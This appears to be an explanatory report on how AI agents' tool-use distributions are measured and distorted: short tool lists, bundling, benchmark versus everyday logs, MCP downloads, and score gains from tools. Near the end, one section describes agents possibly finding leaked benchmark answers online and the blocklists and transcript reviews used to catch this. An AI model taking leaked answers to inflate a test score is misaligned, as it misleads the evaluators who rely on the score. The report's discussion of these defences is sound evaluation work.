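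The number of tools is a poor guide to the range of harmful actions an agent can take. One shell with an internet connection may allow more kinds of harm than a hundred narrow tools, but the same shell in a sealed container allows far fewer. The log may still show an attempt, such as code that tries to contact a mail server and fails, but a model that can detect that it has no connection may never try.

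Evaluators can test a wider range of actions without real risk by simulating tools. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in the survey, has 104 simulated tools, and GPT-4o completed about half of the benchmark's harmful tasks without prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Simulation can also produce false alarms. In ToolEmu, where a language model generates the tools' responses, human reviewers judged that only 68.8% of the identified failures would be real risks outside the simulation.

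## How tool-use shares are calculated and how a short tool list distorts them

As a formula, the tool-use share of a tool f is

p(f) = n(f) / N

where n(f) is the number of calls to f and N is the number of calls to all tools. The shares add up to 1, and together they form the tool-use distribution for one model, one permitted tool set and one set of tasks.

In *IdeaTrail*, Guo (2026) applies this formula to 1,170 synthetic records of an agent developing research ideas. The agent had seven tools and made 122,154 calls. Of these, 62,485 (51.2%) went to a tool for reading documents. Web search accounted for 26.8%, a web page reader for 9.8%, and the tools for writing and editing files together for 9.5%.

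Tool-use shares depend heavily on which tools a benchmark allows. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) give this warning to engineers who use benchmark logs to plan the servers that run agents. A benchmark that allows only a shell, as one version of SWE-bench does, can produce a very different pattern of tool calls from customers' use.

### What happens when the list gets shorter

When tools are removed from the list, their shares fall to zero. The agent does their work with the remaining tools or abandons it. If it moves the work to a tool that runs code, a single call can bundle many operations, so the total number of calls also falls.

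To see how much these effects can differ, suppose an agent with six tools makes 1,000 calls on a set of tasks, and an evaluator then reruns the tasks with only search and Python. The table gives the calls and shares under three assumptions about how the agent adapts.

| Tool | All six tools | Rescaling | Substitution | Substitution and bundling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 300 (30%) | 300 (60%) | 450 (49%) | 450 (66%) |
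| Python | 200 (20%) | 200 (40%) | 470 (51%) | 227 (34%) |
| Spreadsheet | 150 (15%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Browser | 150 (15%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database | 120 (12%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email | 80 (8%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 920 | 677 |

Rescaling is the simplest way to predict the two-tool log from the six-tool one. It assumes that the 500 calls to the removed tools disappear and that the agent uses search and Python exactly as before, without finding new uses for them. Dividing each remaining share by 0.5, the fraction of calls that remain, gives 60% for search and 40% for Python.

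Under substitution, the agent uses Python to open the spreadsheets and query the database, which adds 270 Python calls. It uses search instead of the browser to look things up, which adds 150 search calls, and it no longer sends email. Python now accounts for 470 of 920 calls, or 51%.

With bundling, the agent makes the same substitutions but writes programs that each carry out ten of the 270 moved operations, so those operations take only 27 calls. Python then accounts for 227 of 677 calls, or 34%. That share is 17 points lower than without bundling, even though the agent does just as much work in Python.

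If each program carries out k of the moved operations, Python's share is

(200 + 270/k) / (650 + 270/k)

which falls from 51% at k = 1 towards 31% as k grows. At k = 2.7 it equals 40%, the same figure that rescaling gives, although the agent is behaving quite differently. A log that matches the rescaled prediction is therefore weak evidence that the agent simply carried on as before. The amount of bundling also varies between kinds of work: in *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) report a median of 4 commands per shell call on one workplace benchmark and 1.5 on another.

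### A lower limit on the distortion

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. For tool-use distributions P and Q, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(f) − Q(f)|

where the sum runs over every tool that appears in either distribution. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tool in common. It equals the fraction of calls that would have to go to a different tool to turn one distribution into the other.

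Let P be the distribution with the full list, Q the distribution with the short list, and r the share of calls in P that went to the tools the evaluator later removed. Then TV(P, Q) is at least r, however the agent adapts. The proof takes three steps:

1. Each removed tool has Q(f) = 0, so the differences for the removed tools add up to exactly r.
2. The kept tools had a combined share of 1 − r in P and have a combined share of 1 in Q. Their shares rise by r overall, so the absolute differences for these tools add up to at least r.
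3. The whole sum is therefore at least 2r, and half of it is at least r.

The distance equals r if and only if no kept tool loses share. In the example, the removed tools had 15% + 15% + 12% + 8% = 50% of the calls, so the distance is at least 0.5. It is exactly 0.5 in all three scenarios because search and Python both gain share in each. The distance therefore measures the size of the distortion but doesn't identify which of the three scenarios produced it.

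The distance can also exceed the limit. Suppose the agent bundles its original 200 Python operations too, so that all 470 take 47 calls. Python's share then drops to 9%, below the 20% it had with six tools, and the distance rises to 0.61.

The same calculation works for real logs. The two web tools in Guo's records received 36.5% of the calls. If an evaluator had allowed that agent only those two tools, the new distribution of calls would have been at least 0.63 away from the original.

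This limit holds however the agent behaves, but calculating it requires r, which can only be measured in a run with the longer list. The limit applies to the record of tool use and not to the score, so an agent could solve just as many tasks with two tools as with six and still produce a log 0.5 away from the original.

### Counting calls, tasks, text or time

The formula weights every call equally, although one call may read a single line of a file and another may run a simulation for an hour. Counting something other than calls can change which tool looks most important.

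Yuan and colleagues recorded the number of calls, their average duration and the average length of their results when a Gemma model with its reasoning mode on attempted GAIA in Claude Code. Multiplying these figures out gives very different pictures of the same runs:

| Tool | Calls | Share of calls | Share of tool time | Text returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFetch (reads a web page) | 1,810 | 42% | over 70% | 121,000 tokens |
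| Bash | 1,609 | 38% | about 4% | 660,000 tokens |
| Agent (hands work to a second agent) | 51 | 1% | about 22% | 13,000 tokens |

The model called WebFetch and Bash a similar number of times, but WebFetch took about 16 times as long in total and Bash returned more than five times as much text. The Agent tool accounts for very few calls because each call covers everything the second agent does. This is another form of bundling that doesn't require the model to write any code.

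A few slow calls often take up most of the total tool time. Zhu and colleagues collected about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In Claude Code, calls under a second made up 70% of calls but less than 1% of tool time, while calls over a minute made up 4.9% of calls and 92% of tool time.

Ranking tools by how much text they return gives yet another order. In Guo's records, writing and editing files accounted for 9.5% of calls but only about 0.2% of returned text, because a successful edit returns almost none. Counting returned text helps estimate how fast the model's input grows, but it would make this agent appear to hardly ever write or edit files.

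A few long runs can also dominate the total when calls are pooled across tasks. Suppose an agent makes 90 Python calls and 10 searches on one task, then one Python call and nine searches on each of nine others. Python accounts for 52% of all calls, but its average share per task is only 18%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the total load on the tools and the second describes the average task.

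Failed calls can distort the total in the same way. On the data-analytics benchmark where a Gemma model kept retrying file edits, the edit tool accounted for 51% of all calls. Without failed calls, its share would be about 5%. *AgentLens* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by treating retries as a distinct part of a run and reporting the time spent on failed calls separately.

The harness can also split one operation into several calls. Codex starts a command with one tool and uses another, write_stdin, to wait for the command to finish or to interrupt it. Among the Codex calls that Zhu and colleagues could time, write_stdin accounted for 24% of the calls and 89% of the execution time. Much of the time that commands spent running is therefore counted under write_stdin instead of the tool that started them.

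This may help explain a large difference in *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 26 physics engineering tasks. On the 16 open-ended design tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex averaged 293 terminal calls per task, compared with 76 for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. OpenAI's models in Codex often checked on running commands and simulations, and these checks count as terminal calls. Despite making more calls, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower, with 0.19 against 0.33.

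Momeni and colleagues warn that their counts don't measure effort. They also count a compound call under every kind of tool it involves, so dividing each count by the number of calls would give shares that add up to more than 1. The formula for p(f) works only if each call belongs to exactly one tool.

### Why the name of a tool doesn't reveal its purpose

A log that lists very different actions as "bash" can hide what an agent is doing. Yuan and colleagues divided calls into exploring (reading files, searching) and acting (editing, running commands) to see how agents' behaviour changes during a task. They counted every Bash call as acting. On most benchmarks the agents moved from exploring to acting, but the change was harder to see on Terminal-Bench, where most calls go to Bash. It became clearer when they looked at the commands themselves, because many early commands only listed files.

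Models also differ in the commands they run through Bash, which the tool name alone doesn't show. On DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks, 55% of the Bash commands from a Gemma model with reasoning off were grep, which searches text. Qwen models ran Python in about 38% of theirs. On GAIA, some Bash commands fetched web pages, so web use doesn't always appear under a web tool.

Reading the commands only partly solves the problem. For one Gemma configuration on Terminal-Bench, 65.5% of the commands fell into a category called "other", which mixes rare programs with commands that the researchers' software couldn't interpret. It is also hard to tell from a command such as "python3" whether the program calculated an average, converted a document or queried a database, so someone has to read the code to find out.

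### How the evaluator's list combines with a model's preferences

Even with a long tool list, the distribution of tool use also reflects the model's tool preferences. To measure these preferences, Blankenstein and colleagues wrote 100 requests for each of ten groups of five services. Every service in a group could handle all of that group's requests.

Models tend to favour tools near the top of a list, so the researchers ran each request five times, rotating the order so that each service came first once. They measured the total variation distance between each model's choices and an even split, once for the services and once for their positions in the list. With five options, this distance ranges from 0 for an even split to 0.8 for a model that always makes the same choice.

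| Model | Distance from an even split between services | Distance from an even split between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

An even split would have required 37% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices to go to a different service. DeepSeek's model had the weakest preference between services but relied most on their position in the list.

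The wording of a tool's description explains part of the preference. Models tended to choose services whose descriptions resembled the request, and scrambling the descriptions changed their choices more than scrambling the names did. But seven measured features, including this resemblance, explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each service. Training can also affect the preference. After the researchers trained a small Qwen model further on text about one language-identification service, that service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

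The models are now old, and each request allowed at most one tool call, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents on long tasks. The experiment also measured only which service a model chose, not how well the service worked. Still, preferences this strong make it risky to read a tool's share as a measure of how much the tasks need that tool.

The tasks, the preference and the list can be combined in one formula. If each piece of work takes one call, the share of tool f is

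p(f) = Σ d(j) × c(f | j, T)

where d(j) is the fraction of the calls that serve job j, such as reading a spreadsheet, and c(f | j, T) is the fraction of those calls that go to tool f when the permitted tool set is T. The tasks largely determine d, while c depends on both the model and the list. If only one tool on the list can do a job, c is 1 for that tool whatever the model would have preferred.

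In the invented example, suppose that a second model reads most spreadsheets with Python. With all six tools, it makes 300 Python calls and 50 spreadsheet calls, compared with the original model's 200 and 150. Its other calls are the same. When the evaluator removes everything except search and Python, and both models substitute without bundling, each makes 470 Python calls and 450 searches, so the short list erases the difference between them. The distortion is smaller for the second model because the removed tools accounted for only 40% of its calls.

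A short tool list would hide differences between real agents. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), a Claude Haiku model spent 80.6% of its tool time in Bash and 17.3% in calls to a second agent, while a GLM model spent 98.8% in Bash. If Bash had been the only tool, both models' Bash shares would have been 100%.

Removing only some of the equivalent tools has less predictable effects. Blankenstein and colleagues offered Qwen3 235B two, three or four of the five services for judging a text's sentiment. The model's preference became stronger or weaker depending on which services they kept, and the choice of services mattered more than their number. Shortening a list of similar tools can therefore change how strong a model's preference appears.

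### What a restricted distribution can still show

The distribution of tool calls from a short tool list accurately records what the agent did with those tools. It can help an evaluator set a budget for searches or find an agent that is stuck repeating a failed edit. It also allows fair comparisons between models that had the same tools, tasks and harness. If one model searches 30 times per question and another five times, they work differently under those conditions, although the difference might shrink if both also had a database.

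A low count is informative when the tool was available. The agents that Momeni and colleagues tested could search the web but averaged fewer than five web calls per task, so they evidently did most of the engineering work without the web. In a benchmark with no web tool, the count would be zero whether or not the agents would have searched.

The contents of the calls can also show when the agent used another tool for some of the missing tools' work. If many of its Python programs open spreadsheets, the agent would probably have used a spreadsheet tool at least some of the time, although it might have preferred Python anyway. Abandoned work is harder to detect. The 80 emails in the example leave no calls, so an evaluator would have to look for unfinished tasks or run the agent again with the email tool restored.

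## Which tools agents use in benchmarks and in everyday work

How much a short tool list distorts the record of what agents do depends on how they divide their calls among tools when they have more to choose from. Several teams have recorded how agents divide their calls on benchmarks and in everyday programming.

### One harness on five benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues ran Claude Code, which offers dozens of tools, on five benchmarks. They used two open-weight models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, each with reasoning on and off. For DABStep and SWE-bench Pro (a harder variant of SWE-bench), they used 100 randomly chosen tasks from each. The shares below are percentages of all tool calls.

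| Benchmark | Kind of task | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| ADE-Bench | Data analytics | Read 29.8–41.7% and Bash 23.2–30.0% in three set-ups; Edit 51.2% in the fourth |
| DABStep | Data analysis | Bash 50.5–87.8% |
| GAIA | General assistance | WebFetch 29.4–42.3% in three set-ups; WebSearch 29.7% in the fourth |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software issues | Edit 29.9%, Read 21.7%, Bash 21.0% (Gemma, reasoning on); Bash 32.9%, Read 27.3%, Grep 11.7% (Qwen, reasoning off) |
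| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | Bash 53.2–79.5% |

The harness and the models were the same throughout, so the differences between benchmarks come mainly from the tasks. Agents worked mostly in the shell on DABStep and Terminal-Bench, and relied heavily on web tools for GAIA. Only the 51.2% figure for Edit should be disregarded, because it comes from the loop of failed edits described earlier.

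The model and its reasoning mode also affect which tools an agent uses. Bash's share on DABStep differed by 37 percentage points between the highest and lowest set-ups. On GAIA, Gemma fetched web pages with WebFetch 1,810 times with reasoning on and 123 times with it off.

That drop exaggerates the change, because with reasoning off Gemma often used the shell to reach the web. It made 3,551 Bash calls on GAIA, and 24.8% of its shell commands were curl, a program that sends web requests. If each call contained one command, about 880 web requests were logged as "Bash". Curl also made up 24.2% to 25.2% of Qwen's shell commands on GAIA. With reasoning off, WebFetch accounted for 42% of Qwen's calls, and including curl requests would raise that share to about 54%.

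GAIA was also the main exception to the usual shift from exploring to acting. Agents kept looking things up until the end, and in some setups about 40% of late tool calls were still for reading or searching.

These are mid-sized models in a harness that Anthropic built for its own models, so Claude might use the tools in different proportions. The contrast between benchmarks probably generalizes better than the exact percentages, since any model needs the web to answer a question about an obscure fact.

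### A second harness on three benchmarks

A different harness gives a similar contrast. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces OpenHands-Versa, an agent with a small set of general tools: a shell, a Python interpreter, a file editor, a file viewer, a web search tool, and a browser that it can see and click in. The researchers ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three benchmarks without adapting the tools to any of them, and pooled the tool calls across all tasks in each benchmark.

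On GAIA, 40% of the agent's tool calls were web searches. It also used the browser and short Python programs often, but rarely edited files. It used the shell mainly for supporting tasks, such as installing packages and downloading files.

The Agent Company simulates a software firm, where the agent has to find documents, update project records and message colleagues. The agent mainly used the browser. It made little use of search because it already knew the addresses of the company's websites. The shared drive, issue tracker and chat program all ran in the browser, so messaging a colleague and reading a document would both count as browser calls. As with "bash" in a coding log, the purpose of a call isn't clear from the tool name.

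The third benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, consists of software issues in JavaScript projects, many of them with screenshots. The agent mostly used the shell and the tools for viewing and editing files. It also opened pages in the browser to check that its changes looked right.

Soni and colleagues compared these patterns with those of OpenHands, the coding agent they had extended, running both agents on the same model. OpenHands has no search tool, and on GAIA it relied more on its browser, often trying web addresses that the model had made up. OpenHands-Versa searched first and then chose a page from the results. The browser and search partly substituted for each other, as in the invented six-tool example. The team also changed the browser, the file viewer and the way the agent plans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding search.

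### Many tools on offer, few in regular use

A few tools dominate the logs even when agents have many to choose from, so short tool lists are not the only reason. The logs that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers contain calls to 54 different tools in Claude Code and 31 in Codex. In Claude Code, the three most common tools (Bash, Read and Edit) accounted for over 80% of calls, and the other 51 averaged less than 0.4% each. In Codex, the top three accounted for 95%.

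The benchmark results above fit the same pattern. On DABStep, one set-up made 87.8% of its calls to Bash, although Claude Code also has tools for reading, searching and editing files.

General-purpose tools probably explain much of this. An agent that can use a shell well seldom needs narrower tools. Some tools, such as one for presenting a plan for approval, are also needed only once or twice in a session. A long list of tools can still cover few kinds of tasks. Adding ten more tools for managing code, for example, would not help an agent use a calendar.

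How a harness divides work among its tools also affects the ranking. One of Codex's top three tools is write_stdin, a separate tool for waiting on commands. If Codex returned the output when a command finished, many write_stdin calls would disappear and the other tools' shares would rise.

When most of the calls in a log go to a few tools, that is weak evidence that the list of allowed tools was too short, although only a log from a run with a longer list can show that the agent chose not to use the other tools.

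### What agents do in everyday programming

Two public collections of logs record how agents work on programming tasks that developers chose themselves. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathers logs from developers who had installed Entire, a tool that saves their agent sessions alongside their code. The September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public projects. About 69% come from Claude Code, and the rest come from other agents, including Codex and Cursor.

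Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, instead collected sessions from GitHub's cloud platform, where a developer hands over a task and an agent works on it alone. GitHub displays these logs on public projects, so the researchers did not need developers to opt in. They collected 635,886 sessions from 40,565 projects, from May 2025 to September 2026. GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the runs, and it used a Claude model in most of the sessions that list a model.

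Both teams counted individual calls, but sorted them into different categories. Combining some of the categories makes the two roughly comparable:

| | Baumann and colleagues | Richards and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total calls | 1,996,558 | 28,487,431 |
| Shell | 45.9% | 37.4% |
| Reading, searching and editing files | 39.4% | 39.9% |
| Everything else | 14.7% | 22.7% |

The close match on files is partly coincidental. Baumann and colleagues count text searches run in the shell as searches, which lowers their shell share. Richards and colleagues count reading the output of a running command as a separate shell call, which raises theirs. In their data, "everything else" consists mostly of calls for setting up and reporting progress (14.2% of all calls) and for using GitHub itself, such as posting a comment (3.8%).

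The two samples have different weaknesses. The opt-in sessions come from early adopters of a new logging tool, about 16% are from Entire's own project, and sessions whose results the developer abandoned may be missing. The GitHub collection includes failed sessions, but nearly all of it comes from one agent. Shell and file tools dominate both samples, so neither missing failed sessions nor the habits of a single harness can easily explain their dominance.

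Tools from outside the harness received very few of the calls in the opt-in data. User-installed MCP tools received 1.4% of calls, and the dedicated tools for searching and reading the web received 0.3%. Another 1.6% were shell commands that use a network, such as curl, but this group also includes commands for logging in to other machines and copying files between them.

These logs also give a rough idea of how much a shell-only benchmark changes the recorded tool use. About 41% of the calls in the opt-in data went to tools that are clearly separate from the shell, mostly for reading and editing files. The lower limit in the previous section implies that if the same developers had used a shell-only agent, its tool-use distribution would have been at least 0.41 away from the one recorded, although the work itself might have changed much less.

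Companies hold far larger records. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions in a sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026. The researchers have not released the logs, so others can't sort the calls into the categories above.

### Counting published tools and downloads

Researchers can also study everyday use by looking at which tools people make and install. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 tools from public MCP servers by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Stein estimates that action tools rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

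Stein measured usage by downloads. He collected MCP servers from GitHub and Smithery, a server directory, and used a language model to keep only working servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388. The language model then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and human reviewers agreed with its labels 81% of the time. Stein then looked up each server's download counts in the two main registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools, had download records.

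| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools only read data, but most downloads are of tools that can change things. The first column covers all the tools and the second covers only those with download records, so part of the gap could come from which servers the registries carry. Still, developers evidently publish many tools that few people install.

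The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, puts the starting share of action tools at 24% instead of 27%, which hardly affects the trend. The summary also reports that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and that 95% of these general-purpose downloads were of tools that can act. Much of the rise in action tools therefore reflects the spread of a few very flexible tools, and an agent may use a browser tool only to read.

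A download also says little about how often an agent calls a tool. Suppose server A offers 20 tools for reading data and server B offers two for editing files:

| Count | Server A | Server B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tools | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| Downloads | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Calls | 500 | 50,000 | 99% |

All three percentages are correct, but the first describes what developers have built, the second what people have installed, and the third what agents have done. Downloading a server also installs every tool on it, including those the agent never calls.

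Download counts can overstate or understate use. An automated system that sets up a new virtual machine every night may download the same server each time, whether or not an agent then uses it. But a company that installs a server once from its own private copy may use it all year without adding to the count. Remote servers, including many connectors in chatbot apps, may need no download. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

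The 65% figure leaves out the tools built into each harness, which make up nearly all the calls in the programming logs, so it isn't the share of agents' calls that change something. In the data from Baumann and colleagues, tools for editing and writing files accounted for 16.3% of calls, and tools for reading and searching them for 23.1%. Most of the remaining calls went to the shell, which can do either, so even a complete log of tool names isn't enough to calculate the share of calls that change something.

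### Which differences hold up

Benchmarks and everyday programming differ most clearly in web use. In all four of Yuan and colleagues' GAIA set-ups, a single web tool received at least 29% of calls. In the opt-in programming logs, all the web tools together received 0.3%. Adding every network command in the shell and every MCP call, including those unrelated to the web, raises the total to only 3.3%. The GAIA share is still about nine times as high, and most of the opt-in sessions used the same harness, so the gap is too large to be explained by how the teams counted.

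This difference is between GAIA and programming, though, not between benchmarks and real work in general. GAIA's annotators needed the web for most of its questions. On SWE-bench Pro, agents mostly read and edited files and ran commands, much as they do for developers. An engineer could therefore predict the load from a programming agent better from SWE-bench Pro logs than from GAIA logs.

The shell's share was 37% and 46% in the everyday logs, which is within the 21% to 88% range of the benchmark figures above. The share varies far more from one benchmark to another than between benchmarks and everyday work.

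A smaller difference is how often agents ask the user a question. Agents in the opt-in sessions called a tool for this 8,601 times, or in 0.4% of calls. Qwen with reasoning on tried the same tool once on GAIA, and the call failed. A benchmark without a simulated user has nobody to answer, so it can't measure whether an agent asks when it should.

Tools that account for a small share of calls can still matter. The tool that Claude Code uses to present a finished plan accounts for 0.1% of calls in the opt-in data, but for 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted the agent. Users often stepped in at that point, before the agent had changed any code. User-installed tools, which account for 1.4% of calls, could also be important if they connect the agent to a service that the job depends on. A benchmark without such tools can't test their use, even though adding them might barely change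 the overall distribution of calls.

These logs cannot represent all the work that people give to agents, because they come from programmers, most of whom work on public projects. Zhu and colleagues also warn that their research group's habits may not match those of other organisations. Stein's download data are similarly skewed towards programmers. Tools for software and IT make up 90% of downloads from the package registries but 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, which also counts servers that run remotely.

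Agents aimed at a wider public do quite different work. Stein compares the MCP data with figures for Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, from July to October 2025. Computer and mathematical work accounts for 92% of the MCP downloads but only 30% of Comet's queries. These figures describe the subject of the work, not the tools used, but an agent that fills in forms and books travel is unlikely to use 40% of its calls to read and edit files. Its tool use would probably be closer to that in The Agent Company, where agents did most of their work through the browser.

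## Scores with tools and without tools

The simplest way to test whether tools help a model is to run it on the same questions with and without them and subtract one score from the other. A log of tool calls doesn't show whether the calls helped. Developers often publish both scores for Humanity's Last Exam. Its makers wrote the questions to be hard even for specialists and difficult to answer with a quick web search.

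### Recent pairs of scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives both scores for Opus 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. R&D World (2026) collected the other three pairs below from the developers' documents.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference | Difference as a share of questions missed without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 points | 19% |
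| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% | 7.4 points | 17% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 points | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 points | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 ("with tools" undefined) | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 points | 18% |

GPT-5.5 gained the most points from tools, but it also had the lowest score without them. As a share of the questions each model missed without tools, its gain was about the same as those of Opus 5 and Mythos Preview.

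The label "with tools" covers different set-ups. The next table adds the test described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026). The details for Mythos Preview come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's test of that model.

| Model | Tools | Token limit | Protection against leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Web search, web fetch, code execution, programmatic tool calling | 1 million in both runs | Blocklist; Claude Opus 4.8 reviews transcripts |
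| Claude Fable 5.1 | The same, but web fetch opens only addresses already seen in the run | 1 million in both runs | Blocklist; Claude Opus 5 reviews transcripts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same as Opus 5 | 3 million with tools | Blocklist; Claude Opus 4.6 reviews transcripts |
| GPT-5.5 | Undefined | Not given | Not given |

Programmatic tool calling lets a model call its tools from a program it writes, much as in CodeAct. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers in all three Claude tests. Anthropic describes the exam as the full set of 2,500 questions, not the text-only subset.

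Token limits matter when comparing models. Opus 5 and Mythos Preview tie at 64.7% with tools, but Mythos Preview could use three times as many tokens. Its harness condensed the context every 50,000 tokens so that the run could continue, while Opus 5 ran without context condensing.

### What the difference contains

Tools can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but they can also do the reverse, for example when a misleading web page talks a model out of a correct answer. The difference between the two scores is therefore a net figure:

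S(with tools) − S(without tools) = (gained − lost) / N

where "gained" is the number of questions answered correctly only with tools, "lost" is the number answered correctly only without them, and N is the number of questions. For Opus 5, 8.4 points is a net gain of 210 questions. The tools could have rescued 210 answers and spoiled none, or rescued 310 and spoiled 100.

Tools can help an agent answer more questions correctly by letting it find a fact it didn't know or run a calculation it would otherwise get wrong. The agent may also do better because it has more text to work with and more turns in which to reconsider. Anthropic gave the runs with and without tools the same token limit, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because a model may stop well short of the limit when it has nothing to look up. An agent with tools may also find a leaked copy of the answer.

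Safeguards can also affect the difference. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger protections against misuse on Fable. Yet Fable 5 gained 7.4 points from tools, while Mythos 5 gained 5.5. Chance and refusals may each explain part of that gap. In an independent test reported in DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%.

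ArXivMath takes research-level mathematics problems from the abstracts of recent papers. The test has 49 problems with four attempts at each, or 196 attempts in total. Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them, a gain of one correct attempt. Mythos 5.1 went from 91.3% to 93.9%, a gain of five. Tools added little, but both models already scored so high without them that there was little room for improvement.

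Chartography asks models to read 100 specialised charts, such as contour maps and wind roses. In the run with tools, the model gets an image-cropping tool and a container that holds the image file and standard software libraries. Anthropic reports these scores:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 47.6 points |
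| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 points |

These gains are much larger than those on Humanity's Last Exam. The tools don't include web search, so the gains probably come from enlarging and measuring parts of the image.

### Keeping leaked answers out of the score

Anthropic uses two defences against the copies of Humanity's Last Exam that circulate online, both described in the Opus 5 system card.

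The first is a blocklist of more than 50 patterns. The search and fetch tools both block any web address that matches one. Some patterns cover whole sites, such as Hugging Face and the homework site Course Hero. Others cover a single paper, forum thread or code repository that discusses the exam.

A blocklist stops only the leaks its compilers know about, so a copy at a new address gets through. For BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, Anthropic also blocks every page whose text contains the benchmark's name. Blocking a whole site such as Hugging Face removes much legitimate technical material that an agent might need.

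The second defence is transcript review. After the run, another Claude model reads every transcript and flags any in which the agent appears to have taken an answer from a source about the exam. Anthropic then marks the confirmed cases as wrong. This review can catch leaks from addresses that the blocklist misses, but the reviewer could easily overlook a page that repeats a question and its answer without mentioning the exam. Marking confirmed cases as wrong is slightly harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions without the leaked answer.

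Neither defence deals with answers that a model memorised in training. Memorised answers raise both scores, so they mostly cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. They can also shrink the difference, because tools can't raise the score on a question that the model already answers correctly from memory.

### An experiment with five settings

In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) went beyond comparing two scores. They studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that answer questions about images by writing code to crop a picture or calculate a value. In one example, an agent asked to name the material of a glove in a photograph wrote code that only displayed the same photograph again, and then answered. A model without tools answered correctly at the first attempt.

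The researchers compared five settings:

- **Full tool use:** the agent runs as its developers released it.
- **No tools:** the same agent runs with an instruction not to write code.
- **Text-only reasoner:** a separate model sees the images but has never learned to call tools. The team trained it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on data from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's, after rewriting the tool steps as ordinary reasoning.
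- **Call only:** the agent's tool call stays in the transcript, but an empty placeholder replaces the result.
- **Result only:** the result stays in the transcript, but the call disappears.

In the last two settings, the researchers edited the agent's existing transcripts and had the model write a new final answer. If a tool's result supplies information the agent needs, deleting the result should hurt the new answer more than deleting the call.

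The tests covered 15 benchmarks in four areas: real-world images, reading text in images, charts, and mathematics. Across all 15, full tool use raised the average score by only 0.3 points for DeepEyesV2 and 0.5 for Thyme. DeepEyesV2 scored higher with tools on six benchmarks and lower on nine. The table shows the six benchmarks where its scores differed most between settings, with OCRBench converted to a percentage.

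| Benchmark | Full tool use | Call only | Result only | No tools | Text-only reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeBench (real-world images) | 41.5% | 39.0% | 34.1% | 33.1% | 42.2% |
| OCRBench (text in images) | 81.4% | 80.5% | 82.8% | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 88.1% | 87.1% | 80.2% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 52.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 51.6% |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 37.8% | 36.2% | 29.9% | 43.1% | 46.3% |
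| DynaMath (mathematics) | 57.6% | 57.5% | 48.4% | 57.9% | 56.8% |

### Which problems the tools solved

Average scores with and without tools could be similar even if the problems solved were different, so Guo and colleagues also compared the answers one by one. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, the no-tools agent or the text-only reasoner also solved 93.2%. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

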